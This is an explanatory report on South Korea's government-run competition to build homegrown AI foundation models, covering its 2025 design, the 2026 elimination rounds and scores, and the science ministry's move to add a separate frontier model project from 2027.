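# South Korea's split of its homegrown AI model program into two tracks from 2027

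## What South Korea's homegrown AI model project set out to do in 2025

The competition for homegrown AI models run by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) began in June 2025. Its official title was the Independent AI Foundation Model project, shortened in Korean to Dokpamo. The original design covered both frontier AI development and practical uses in industry, which the ministry now wants to separate. On 2 October 2026 it announced a new project, starting in 2027, to build a frontier AI model with a planned 4.7 trillion won of state equity. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the existing competition would continue, with more weight on particular industries and practical uses.

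### Basic terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on very large datasets and used as the basis for other products, such as chatbots, coding tools or systems for reading medical records. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which works mainly with text. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose performance is at or near the best in the world at a given date, so a model can lose the label when better ones are released.

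Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, inside the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with suitable machines can download, run and adapt the model. Developers train and run large models mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), which are expensive and scarce, so much of the Korean program deals with how to allocate them.

"Sovereign AI" means a country's ability to build and run AI that it controls, without depending on foreign suppliers. In 2025 the South Korean government emphasized building such AI. *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development* (Choi, 2025) lists the project's aims as a globally competitive Korean model, less reliance on foreign technology and a larger domestic AI industry. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) says the project was meant to end technological, cultural and economic-security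 dependence on global models. The contest between the teams was also the first step towards President Lee Jae-myung's main campaign pledge on AI, according to Daum's *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM*. The GPUs that the state arranged for the teams came from Nvidia, an American company, so the independence the project sought covered the model but not the hardware.

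### From a national team to a contest of five

In February 2025 officials presented a forerunner of the plan, called the "World Best LLM" project. The Asia Business Daily described it as a national team in which companies would form a consortium and pool their resources and capital, while the state would add money for GPUs and talent. By the time the ministry opened applications on 20 June, the plan had changed from a single team to a competition among several.

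The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported that the ministry and three of its agencies would choose up to five "elite teams", mainly Korean AI companies and institutions, alone or in consortia. Each team had to include undergraduate or graduate students. Teams could propose their own technical strategy as long as they aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of recent global models. Evaluations every six months, starting in December 2025, would reduce the number of teams.

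Fifteen consortia had applied when the call closed on 21 July. A document review cut them to ten, and after presentations at the end of July the ministry announced five on 4 August:

- Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver
- SK Telecom, a mobile operator
- LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the LG group
- NC AI, which comes out of the games industry
- Upstage, a startup

The judges assessed technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals and strategy, and the expected impact and contribution. Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the science university KAIST were not selected, though The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* lists KAIST as a partner in four of the five winning consortia.

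The plan was to go from five teams to two in three cuts, one every half-year. The ministry moved the first evaluation from December to the first half of January 2026, and The Korea Times (2025) reported that the two finalists would be named by the first half of 2027 at the latest. The last cut is now scheduled for February 2027.

The state provided support in kind or as money for a specified purpose, and took no stake in the companies. The support had three parts, and what the teams received in August differed somewhat from the offer in the June call.

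GPUs were the largest form of support. Under the call, each team was to get about 500 at first and more than 1,000 if it survived the evaluations. In August the ministry set the initial amount at either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100 for each of Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none at that stage because the ministry had chosen to lease the chips from them. They were to become eligible in the second half of 2026, by which time the state expected to have bought its own GPUs.

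All five teams asked for data. The ministry planned to buy 10 billion won of copyrighted data jointly for them and to supply broadcasting and video material worth 20 billion won. Each team would also get 2.8 billion won to build and process its own datasets, slightly less than the 3 to 5 billion won in the June call.

Talent funding was the smallest part of the support. The state offered to match up to 2 billion won a year of the cost of bringing in outstanding researchers from abroad, but only Upstage applied. The state said it would continue this funding through 2027, even as teams dropped out.

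The ministry had budgeted 157.6 billion won for leasing GPUs, close to four fifths of the initial funding. Adding the data items brings the sum to about 202 billion won before any talent money, if the broadcasting figure is a total for all five teams. The Korea Times put the whole package at around 200 billion won.

### What counted as a Korean model

In August 2025 the ministry commended the five teams for "pursuing the essence of sovereign AI" by building models "from scratch", according to a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). For the first evaluation, the ministry set three criteria for what counted as an independent model, which Digital Today listed.

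The first excluded derivative models. A developer can fine-tune a finished foreign model, which means training it a little further on new material, at low cost. The resulting model may be useful in Korean, but nearly all of its ability comes from the original.

Models that handle pictures or sound usually contain an encoder, which converts an image or a recording into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Under the second criterion, the ministry would not accept an encoder whose weights came from outside and stayed "frozen", meaning that the team did not train them further. The third criterion, which underlay the other two, required the team to do the whole job itself, from designing the model through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from the bulk of its data.

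The project did not ban outside material. Officials accepted that everyone uses open-source code and published methods. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* reported that, at a January 2026 briefing, the ministry called external encoders a common approach and objected only to frozen weights. That distinction mattered to Naver Cloud, which had used encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen model and was eliminated in the first round.

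The frozen-weights rule makes more sense as a test of skill than as a test of security. A foreign supplier can cut off an online service, but not a model file that a Korean company has already downloaded. A company that only borrows such files, however, hasn't proven that it can make the next one itself. But critics in The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* complained that the ministry had never clearly defined "from scratch" for the first round. When the second round began, Digital Today found that teams were already working on their models even though the detailed criteria were still unpublished.

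### The 95 percent target

The project aimed for "≥95% performance against leading global models", according to the ministry's English-language announcement of June 2025, as quoted in ACerS Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*. The quoted phrase doesn't specify which models or tests would be used for the comparison.

The June call defined the reference group as global models released within the past six months, without naming any. Choi mentioned OpenAI's GPT as an example. When the ministry advertised for an additional team in January 2026, it repeated the figure and again referred to the latest global models. The reference group was therefore meant to change as new models were released.

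The ministry left the method of evaluation more open. The call described three kinds of evaluation: a contest judged by the public and by experts; Korean and international benchmarks, along with checks of Korean-language performance and safety; and a count of the derivative models other developers had made from a team's model. Only the benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that give each model a score, lend themselves to a percentage. Most of them were in English, however, and in July 2025 the ministry set aside 2.4 billion won to build test sets that reflected Korean culture and social values. In August it said it would decide how to combine these measures for the first evaluation in consultation with the teams being evaluated.

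Kim (2025), a director at the National Information Society Agency, one of the agencies running the call, presented an international ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives some idea of the starting point. LG's EXAONE 4.0 was eleventh with 64 points, about 88 percent of the 73 scored by the leader, Grok 4, from the American company xAI. Meeting the 95 percent target would have taken 69.35 points. Five models, all American, scored higher than that, and the best Chinese model, Qwen3, just missed it with 69. This was one index, and the ministry had not adopted it as the official measure, but on that evidence the target was ambitious without being absurd. LG promised more than 100 percent of the performance of the world's top models.

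The difficulty is that the world's best model keeps improving. In a hypothetical example, a Korean model starts at 95 and the best model at 100, on a scale with no upper limit. The Korean model then stays at 95 while the best model gains ten points every six months.

| Time | Leader | Korean model | Share of leader's score | Score needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 95 | 95.0% | 95.0 |
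| 6 months | 110 | 95 | 86.4% | 104.5 |
| 12 months | 120 | 95 | 79.2% | 114.0 |
| 18 months | 130 | 95 | 73.1% | 123.5 |

The Korean model's capability has not changed, but it has gone from meeting the target to missing it by more than 20 percentage points. After a team meets the target, it has to gain 9.5 points for every 10 the leader gains to keep meeting it.

The choice of test can hide this or exaggerate it. In another invented example, the leader scores 98 out of 100 on an old test and the Korean model scores 94. The ratio is 96 percent, and further progress by the leader can barely lower it because the leader can gain only two more points. If the same two models score 60 and 36 on a harder test, the ratio is 60 percent. The ratio of benchmark scores therefore doesn't measure relative ability, and whoever picks the benchmarks has a large influence on which models pass.

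The ministry expected the technology to change rapidly, so it chose half-yearly evaluations, and it seems to have tied the target to recent releases for the same reason. This lends some support to a complaint that the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon made in September 2026, when officials were citing American and Chinese progress as grounds for a rethink. In a post quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), Han objected that both countries had already been moving ahead when the project began. The weak spot in the design was the supply of GPUs. The target rose automatically with the world's best models, but the GPU allowance was due to go from about 500 per team to somewhat over 1,000, however fast the leaders' own computing grew.

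### One program, two aims

As well as setting performance goals, the ministry required applicants in June 2025 to say how they would widen public access to AI and support its use in government, the economy and society, and those plans counted in the selection. The state's share of the cost depended partly on how openly a team released its model. The evaluations also counted derivative models, which gave teams another reason to make their models accessible, because other developers only build on a model that they can get and afford to run.

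Among the winning teams, Naver Cloud proposed a national AI service platform and an open marketplace for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Upstage wanted to serve the public for three years and reach more than 10 million users. SK Telecom planned agents for everyone, plus services for manufacturing, cars, games and robotics. NC AI offered a model with 200 billion parameters and a set of industry-specific models, and LG AI Research promised to speed up the use of AI across industries.

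Government documents listed the two aims together. Kim's slides list "Securing Global Top AI Models" under the elite-team program, next to AI access for all and the use of AI in public services and the economy. The national agenda of September 2025, as summarized by 김 (2026) in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, puts support for an independent model in the same line as "AI for all" and the conversion of industry to AI. A few months later, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the action plan of the presidential AI strategy committee, called for a world-class general model as the base for "AI for all" and for specialized models in fields such as medicine and biotechnology. It also called for the health ministry to plan a medical model based on the one the science ministry's teams were developing.

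The two aims are compatible in principle, since a strong general model gives hospitals and factories something to adapt, but they compete for the same engineers and GPUs. A team trying to get the world's best scores wants the largest model it can train, while a factory or local government office usually wants one that is cheap, fast and good at a few things. The 2025 design set no priority between the aims for a team that lacked the resources for both.

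Accounts of the project's aims have since differed. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October 2026 that it had pursued both wider use of AI in industry and the public sector and a world-class model, naming wider use first. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, as saying that the purpose at the start "was actually to develop a frontier model at the time". The 2025 documents include both aims, as Bae said, but they are closer to Choi's account of which came first, because they set a numerical target only for performance.

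## What the elimination rounds of 2026 produced

The five teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and the science ministry announced the result of the first evaluation on 15 January 2026. It had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Motif Technologies, a startup, joined after an extra call for applicants and was eliminated in the second round on 18 August. A third evaluation is due to reduce the remaining three teams, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, to two by February 2027.

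### The first round and the independence rule

Teams could earn 100 points: 40 from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. Digital Today reported that the benchmark score combined 10 points from the National Information Society Agency's own tests, 20 from a common set of 13 international benchmarks, and 10 from five benchmarks on which each team measured itself against a foreign model it had chosen as its target. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 professional users, including heads of AI startups, tried the models on websites the teams had built.

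LG AI Research came first or joint first in every part of the evaluation. It scored 14.4 out of 20 on the common benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from the experts (average 28.56) and the full 25 from the users (average 20.76). The ministry published the best score in each part but withheld the other totals to avoid harming the companies.

LG and Upstage both got full marks on the easiest part, the benchmarks against targets the teams had chosen themselves. LG had compared its model, K-EXAONE, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and The Korea Times reported that K-EXAONE reached 104 percent of their performance. Both comparison models are open-weight, and neither was the best available. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, who presented the results, acknowledged that a gap with the top models remained but pointed out that some teams had passed 100 percent of their targets.

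NC AI failed because of its benchmark scores. Naver Cloud scored in the top four, high enough to survive, but the ministry eliminated it after ruling that its model was not independent.

The ministry assessed independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. Technically, a team had to train the model itself, starting from untrained weights. On policy, it had to be able to develop and operate the model in any situation, free of restrictive licenses and outside control. Ethically, it had to respect licenses and disclose what it had drawn on.

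Naver was eliminated over frozen encoder weights that its technical report had disclosed. Ryu told reporters that many of the experts had raised the weights as a technical limitation. According to Inven Global, Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry had already closed the evaluation. Critics had also complained about how SK Telecom and Upstage credited earlier work, but the experts treated that as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance.

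The decision correctly applied a crude rule. At the same briefing, Ryu promised more specific standards for later rounds, with points based on how much of the training a team had done itself. With such scoring, Naver might well have lost a few points and kept its place.

The rule also covers less than the word "independent" suggests, because it applies to weights but not to designs or data. SK Telecom's second-round model uses an attention method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its largest source of English text is a dataset published by Nvidia. SK Telecom discloses in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) that it also generated some of its training text with "stronger open-source models". Upstage started 2.3 percent of its second model's weights from those of its first, which the rule allows because Upstage had trained them. All of this is normal practice, but a model can therefore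 count as Korean while using a good deal of foreign research.

### Who was eliminated and who never took part

Press accounts have blurred this. Nam, for example, grouped Naver, Kakao and Motif together as developers that went out after failing to meet the evaluation criteria. Kakao never took part in an evaluation. The record, based on the ministry's announcements as Digital Today and others reported them, is:

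- The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026.
- It passed over Motif in 2025, added it as a fourth team in 2026 and eliminated it in August.
- It turned down Kakao and KT in 2025, and neither has been in the competition since.

The extra call in January was open to any capable company, including the two that had just lost. Within three days Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao had all said they were not considering it, as The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported. Many in the industry thought the risk of losing again outweighed the benefits. The call restored the field to four, as intended, but without the companies best known to the public.

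### The second round

The ministry kept the 40, 35 and 25-point split but replaced most of the benchmarks. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 now depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of areas such as agent work, coding and scientific reasoning into one number. The other 15 came from the National Information Society Agency's tests. A panel of ordinary citizens now decided 10 of the 25 user points. More than 1,400 people applied to join the panel. The ministry drew 200 at random, with quotas for age and gender, and 185 took part.

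The full scores, from the Edaily reporter Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, were:

| Part (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National Information Society Agency tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
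| Professional users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The ministry took nine days to release all these numbers. On 18 August it gave only averages and the gaps between first and last place. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that critics objected because the project was publicly funded, and that the ministry named the leader in each part on 20 August. It released the rest on 27 August, after Motif had asked for the details and the other teams had agreed.

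Motif had the best index score by a wide margin but finished last. Compared with LG, the team just above it, Motif scored 4.1 points higher on the index but 0.1 lower on the agency's tests, 2.4 lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users. Ryu said that the public panel had not been decisive, and Motif would indeed have finished last without it. Motif would also have finished last, by 0.3 points, without the professional users. If both panels had been excluded, LG would have finished last with 50.1 points, and the other three teams would have scored between 51.5 and 51.8.

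The ranking also depended on how the ministry converted index scores into points. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, pointed out that a 16-point gap between Motif and LG on the index shrank to about 4 points in the total because the ministry divided the raw scores by four. The best model in the world scored 63 on that index in August, so no team could get close to the full 25 points. If the ministry had given the best Korean team 25 points and scaled the others to match, Motif would have beaten LG by about 1.3 points. If it had scaled every team against the world leader's 63, LG would have stayed ahead by 0.8. All three formulas are defensible. The ministry had agreed on its formula with the teams beforehand and said nobody had objected.

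Motif complained about the users, arguing that people who know which company made a model may favor a famous conglomerate over a startup. This is plausible, and hiding the names would have easily ruled it out. Users also had reasons to mark Motif down. Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation*, reported that Motif's public test version in July garbled a line of the Korean national anthem and mixed English words into the lyrics. But Upstage's test version made up a fourth verse of the same anthem, and users still gave Upstage 4 points more. The professional users tried websites that the teams had built, so their scores partly reflect the quality of the websites.

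Others suspected Motif of training for the test. Motif acknowledged buying datasets related to the index but denied cramming, and said it had also done well in categories where the data didn't help. *AfterQuery Celebrates the Release of Motif 3*, by the vendor's Sam J. and Spencer M., describes AfterQuery as the model's only data partner. Ryu said the ministry had consulted the agency responsible for the test and found no evidence of systematic memorization. That answers the charge of cheating, but practice on the kinds of task in the index could still have improved the model's index scores more than its ordinary conversation in Korean.

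### The models that the three remaining teams built

SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif all built mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many separate blocks, called experts, but use only a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Their active size is therefore much smaller than their total size, and it largely determines how much computing each token takes.

**SK Telecom** submitted A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The company trained it from scratch on 512 B200 GPUs for about 70 days, or about 860,000 GPU-hours. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens of text but used 8.2 trillion in the main training phase because its computing budget and schedule were limited.

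The model is strongest in mathematics and Korean. It scored 97.1 percent on AIME26, a set of American competition problems, and 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the gold-medal threshold. It scored 80.5 percent on KMMLU-Pro, a Korean test of professional knowledge, the highest of the eight models SK Telecom compared. It is much weaker at agent work, which involves using tools to carry out long tasks. SK Telecom attributed this to doing little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on such tasks.

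**Upstage** submitted Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The company filtered 20 trillion tokens down to 10 trillion for the main training phase, then continued training on selected and longer documents, bringing the total to about 12 trillion. It then trained twelve specialist versions, for areas such as coding, search and office work, and used them as teachers for a single model.

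According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 on nine Korean benchmarks, just above the 84.9 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a slightly larger Chinese model. Upstage, which developed Solar Open 2, wrote three of the nine benchmarks. On the six public ones, the lead narrows to 83.9 against 83.6. Solar Open 2 also beat the closed American models in the comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but both are small, fast versions, so the result is little evidence of how it compares with the most capable models.

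**LG AI Research** increased its model's size the most. Its first-round model, K-EXAONE, had 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tested it on web searches in Korean. Han and Kim give 750 billion for the second-round model, K-EXAONE 2.0. The second model ranked ninth in the world on a measure of how well models avoid making things up. Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026) reported that, after the result, LG said its work in the round laid the groundwork for a flagship-scale model. That may help explain why such a large model scored so low on the index.

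### How far behind they were

The Artificial Analysis index also scores the best American models of the same month. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) gives their scores as of 13 August. The last column shows each score as a share of the leader's.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Share of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 63 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 | 98% |
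| GPT 5.6 | OpenAI | 61 | 97% |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47.4 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37.4 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35.0 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31.0 | 49% |

The government said a team needed more than 57 points to meet the 95 percent target, although 95 percent of the leader's 63 points is nearly 60. No Korean team came close to either score, and the three that advanced reached between 49 and 59 percent.

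In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 88 percent as high as the leader on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so the fall to 49 percent can't be due entirely to Korean models falling further behind. The newer tests give more weight to agent work, where the Korean models are weakest. But the leading companies have made much of their recent progress in agent work, so a target defined by the best current models has to include it.

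SK Telecom's report includes results from individual tests run by the same firm, which offer the best comparison with Chinese open-weight models. In one of them, Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Motif 3 scored 74.9, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 at 65.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both scored 61.8, and A.X K2 scored 36.0.

GDPval rates models on professional office work, using a scale like the one in chess. GLM-5.1 scored 1257, Kimi-K2.6 1190 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1189. Upstage reported 1128 for Solar Open 2, and A.X K2 scored 1031. The gap to the best Chinese models is probably wider, because SK Telecom used DeepSeek's smaller Flash model in this comparison rather than the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro.

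By August, the remaining teams could match good Chinese open-weight models in mathematics and Korean, but the only Korean team that could compete with those models in agent work had just been eliminated.

### What the project gained

Both teams with detailed reports improved quickly between rounds. SK Telecom's first model, A.X K1, scored 8.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and A.X K2 scored 27.8 percent after training on less text. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, Upstage's score rose from 15.4 to 70.4 percent. The companies measured these results themselves, but gains that large within about seven months are hard to dismiss. The teams had learned how to keep a very large training run stable and how to choose better data.

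SK Telecom has released A.X K2 for download, and Motif 3 has an MIT license, which permits almost any use. Ryu had said that part of the program's purpose was to give participants scarce GPUs and have them release their results as open source in return.

The evidence on recognition and talent is weaker. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, raised its count of notable Korean models for 2025 from five to eight, including all five from the competition. That put South Korea third after the United States and China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Stanford made the change after the science ministry asked it to check again. The count also doesn't measure how good the models are. An unnamed industry official told Nam that the project had enlarged the pool of skilled people. That seems likely, since several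 companies trained large models they might not have attempted otherwise, but nobody has measured the increase.

### What the format cost

On 2 October, Ryu conceded to reporters that the competition had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated", as Nam quoted him. He added that the ministry had known of this risk from the start but considered it unavoidable, because hard competition was needed to make up for limited resources.

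The stigma of elimination was a large part of why Naver Cloud and NC AI stayed away in January. It also made it hard for the ministry to decide whether to publish scores. The ministry believed that publishing the leaders in the first round had made them look better than their scores justified and marked the rest as failures, but withholding them in the second round made people doubt the result. The stigma also didn't reliably reflect ability, since Naver Cloud had enough points to stay in and Motif had the best index score of any Korean team.

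Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The two rounds offer some support for that. In the first, teams could earn a quarter of the benchmark points against rivals they chose themselves. The second used a demanding international index, but the scoring formula reduced the differences between scores. The ministry defended setting new criteria each round as a "moving target" that keeps up with the technology, but the changes also meant that the scores could not be used to measure progress between rounds.

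The selection has also been slow. The cut scheduled for February 2027 will come 20 months after the June 2025 call and will still leave two teams. In January, Ryu had expected to have the two finalists by the end of 2026.

During the elimination rounds, the state divided its GPUs among three to five teams. The three remaining teams are to get about 1,000 B200s each, up from 768 in the second round, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Renting them costs about 40 billion won per team. In August the ministry was already considering whether to devote all of these resources to a single large model. With more computing, a team might train on more data, such as the 8 trillion tokens SK Telecom left unused.

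The results also show the risk of choosing too early. The two largest of the four second-round models had the lowest index scores, and Motif 3 beat LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 by 16 points with less than half the parameters. If the ministry had backed a single team in January, the obvious choice would have been LG, which had led every part of the first round. Seven months later, LG had the lowest index score of the four, and a company that the ministry had turned down in 2025 had the highest.

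## Why the ministry added a frontier project, April to September 2026

In the spring of 2026, months before the second-round results in August, the science ministry began planning a much larger project to build a frontier model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon and Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung trace the plan to April, when the American company Anthropic released a preview of its model Claude Mythos. The ministry asked for money in May and spoke publicly of two tracks in July. At first it wanted the two finalists of the foundation model project to build the frontier model, but by October it had decided on a new competition that other companies could enter.

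### From Claude Mythos to the May budget request

At a press briefing on 2 October, Ryu said the Mythos preview had made officials question whether the foundation model project should stay on its existing path. According to the technology news site ZDNet Korea, he said officials had consulted companies and experts from April to mid-June and found broad agreement that AI competition had moved to a different level since Mythos. The ministry concluded that the existing project was too small to be an adequate response.

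Ryu's answer was about scale, and he didn't single out anything Mythos could do. Bae was a little more specific when he defended the frontier project in parliament on 6 October, pointing to cybersecurity threats and to problems that nobody had been able to solve. Those are probably the areas where Mythos had impressed or worried officials.

Both men gave this account about six months after the event, and the dates don't fit it perfectly. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had prepared the project in time for the May budget request. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reported that the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha dated the draft to 29 May, about two weeks before the consultations ended. The companies and experts may well have shaped the plan, but the ministry asked for the money before it had finished consulting them.

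The Korean teams' low scores on the Artificial Analysis index came out in August, so they can't have prompted a request made in May. At most, they strengthened the case for a plan the ministry already had.

### Two tracks in public, July to early September

Bae described the plan publicly on 20 July, at a press conference marking his first year in office. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026) quotes him as saying that the foundation model project had been aimed at public services and industrial use of AI, and that the government was now adding a frontier model to compete with the world's best. He thought this would take at least 3.5 trillion won and said he was discussing it with the finance authorities. He called the investment essential if South Korea was to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

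His description made the two projects look complementary because it left out the first project's target of 95 percent of the performance of leading models. Given that target, the frontier project looks more like a second attempt at the same goal with far more money.

On 27 August, nine days after the second-round result, Bae told a government strategy meeting that AI trends were changing every three to six months. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, he asked whether evaluation and competition methods designed a year and a half earlier were still valid. He promised to review how the state concentrated its investment. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said that during the second evaluation alone, developers worldwide had shifted sharply towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding.

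The ministry's 2027 budget proposal followed on 1 September and included about 5.6 trillion won for top-tier AI models and technology. Officials were then still looking at ways to link the two projects. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, expected the link to come after the third-stage evaluation in early 2027. 서 also mentioned a common complaint that the elimination format was slow and spread GPUs too thinly in the early rounds.

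Such a link would have fitted the plan to hand frontier development to the two finalists, so the plan may still have been under consideration at the start of September. But it would also have fitted a looser arrangement, such as bonus points for the finalists in a new competition.

On 8 September, officials said the ministry planned to invest 4.7 trillion won in a Korean model on a par with the world's frontier models, and to set up an independent fund for it. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reported that the details were still undecided. The planned fund was an early public sign that the ministry was moving away from the in-kind support and grants it had used since 2025.

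### Confusion at the end of September

In late September, Korean media reported that the ministry was reviewing the whole foundation model project and might drop the final evaluation. They also reported that the ministry was considering a special purpose company that would exist solely to develop a frontier model.

The ministry's first responses, on 29 September, didn't entirely agree. At a cloud computing forum that morning, Ryu accepted that people could disagree about the project's direction and attributed the reports to discussions about the following year's programs (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 방향 여러 의견 있어…중요한 시기 실기하지 않을 것*). Later that day, a ministry official denied that the third evaluation might be dropped (김, 2026, *독파모 중단 없다"…과기정통부, 3차 평가 예정대로 추진*). But in a statement quoted by Nam, the ministry said only that there was no decision on whether to terminate the project, and added that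 the government "fully recognizes the need to concentrate financial support" on top-tier models.

Bae tried to end the speculation with a Facebook post that night, though some Korean outlets date it to 30 September. He wrote that the foundation model project would continue, that the ministry would complete the third evaluation as planned, and that South Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. The news site iNews24 reported that he called the two projects a pair of pillars, with the frontier project pushing past the country's technical limits and the foundation model project getting Korean AI into use across industry and society.

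The post made clear that the ministry didn't intend to replace one project with the other. But the relationship between the two remained unclear, and the briefing on 2 October made it even less clear. Ryu spoke of converting the existing project to two tracks, raising its development goal to the frontier and spreading the models it had already produced. He preferred to call this evolution or expansion rather than absorption.

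That night the ministry clarified that the frontier project was new and separate. Reporters had heard earlier that day that the plan was a single project with two branches. The ministry said the confusion had come from trying to convey that the two projects weren't completely cut off from each other.

### The abandoned plan for the two finalists

Park asked Bae in parliament on 23 October how the frontier project had come about. Bae said the ministry had originally considered asking the two companies that survived the third evaluation to develop the frontier model, without requiring them to apply again.

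The problem was the size of the support. The foundation model project gave each company about 1,000 GPUs, and the frontier project would provide 10,000 or more. Bae said that such a sudden increase would have raised the issue of favoring particular companies. After talks with the finance authorities, the ministry made two changes:

- It would choose the developer through a new open competition.
- It would provide the money as equity investment instead of a grant.

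A grant gives the state no share in the company that receives it, even if the money helps make the owners rich. If the state takes equity instead, it owns part of the developer and can share in any gains. The switch from grants to equity addresses the complaint that public money is a gift to a chosen firm, but it also exposes the state to losses if the company does badly.

Bae had good reason to expect such a complaint. The ministry's 2026 budget contained more than 2 trillion won for GPUs, and critics had said that the benefits went mainly to foreign chip companies and the few Korean firms able to take on large projects (장, 2026, *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*).

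The competition's history made the risk greater. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply for the extra place in January 2026, when it offered a chance at roughly 1,000 GPUs. They might have applied for a chance at 10,000. Motif lost its place in August by 3.2 points and filed a formal objection. If the ministry had then offered the remaining companies ten times as many GPUs, the four that had left could have complained that it changed the prize after they were out.

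The new design does not reduce the concentration of state support, however. The ministry now plans to support one developer or group, instead of the two companies in the earlier plan. It changed who can compete and what the state gets for its money, which addresses an objection to the procedure but not the objection that 10,000 GPUs is too much state support for any single private company.

A smaller version of the same problem remains. Ryu said on 2 October that the ministry was considering giving the two finalists some advantage in the frontier competition, because they had relied on the original policy and had reason to expect something from it. But he also wanted companies that had never taken part, including startups, to have a fair chance, and he didn't want consideration for the finalists to distort how the state allocated its resources. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될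 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, the ministry hadn't yet decided how large the advantage should be. A large one would bring back much of the favoritism that the open competition was supposed to prevent.

### The case for a frontier project

Most of the reasons officials gave for having two tracks are reasons to build a frontier model, but they don't by themselves explain why a separate program should build one.

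Ryu mainly argued that the state had to concentrate its resources instead of dispersing them. He said this was the answer when the ministry asked companies and experts whether South Korea could catch up by keeping the elimination format and simply handing out more GPUs. About 1,000 GPUs per company, he said, would not be enough to keep up with frontier models.

The second round gives this argument some support, since SK Telecom left about half of its text unused because it lacked computing power and time. But Motif 3 beat much larger models on the index, so computing power isn't the only thing limiting Korean developers.

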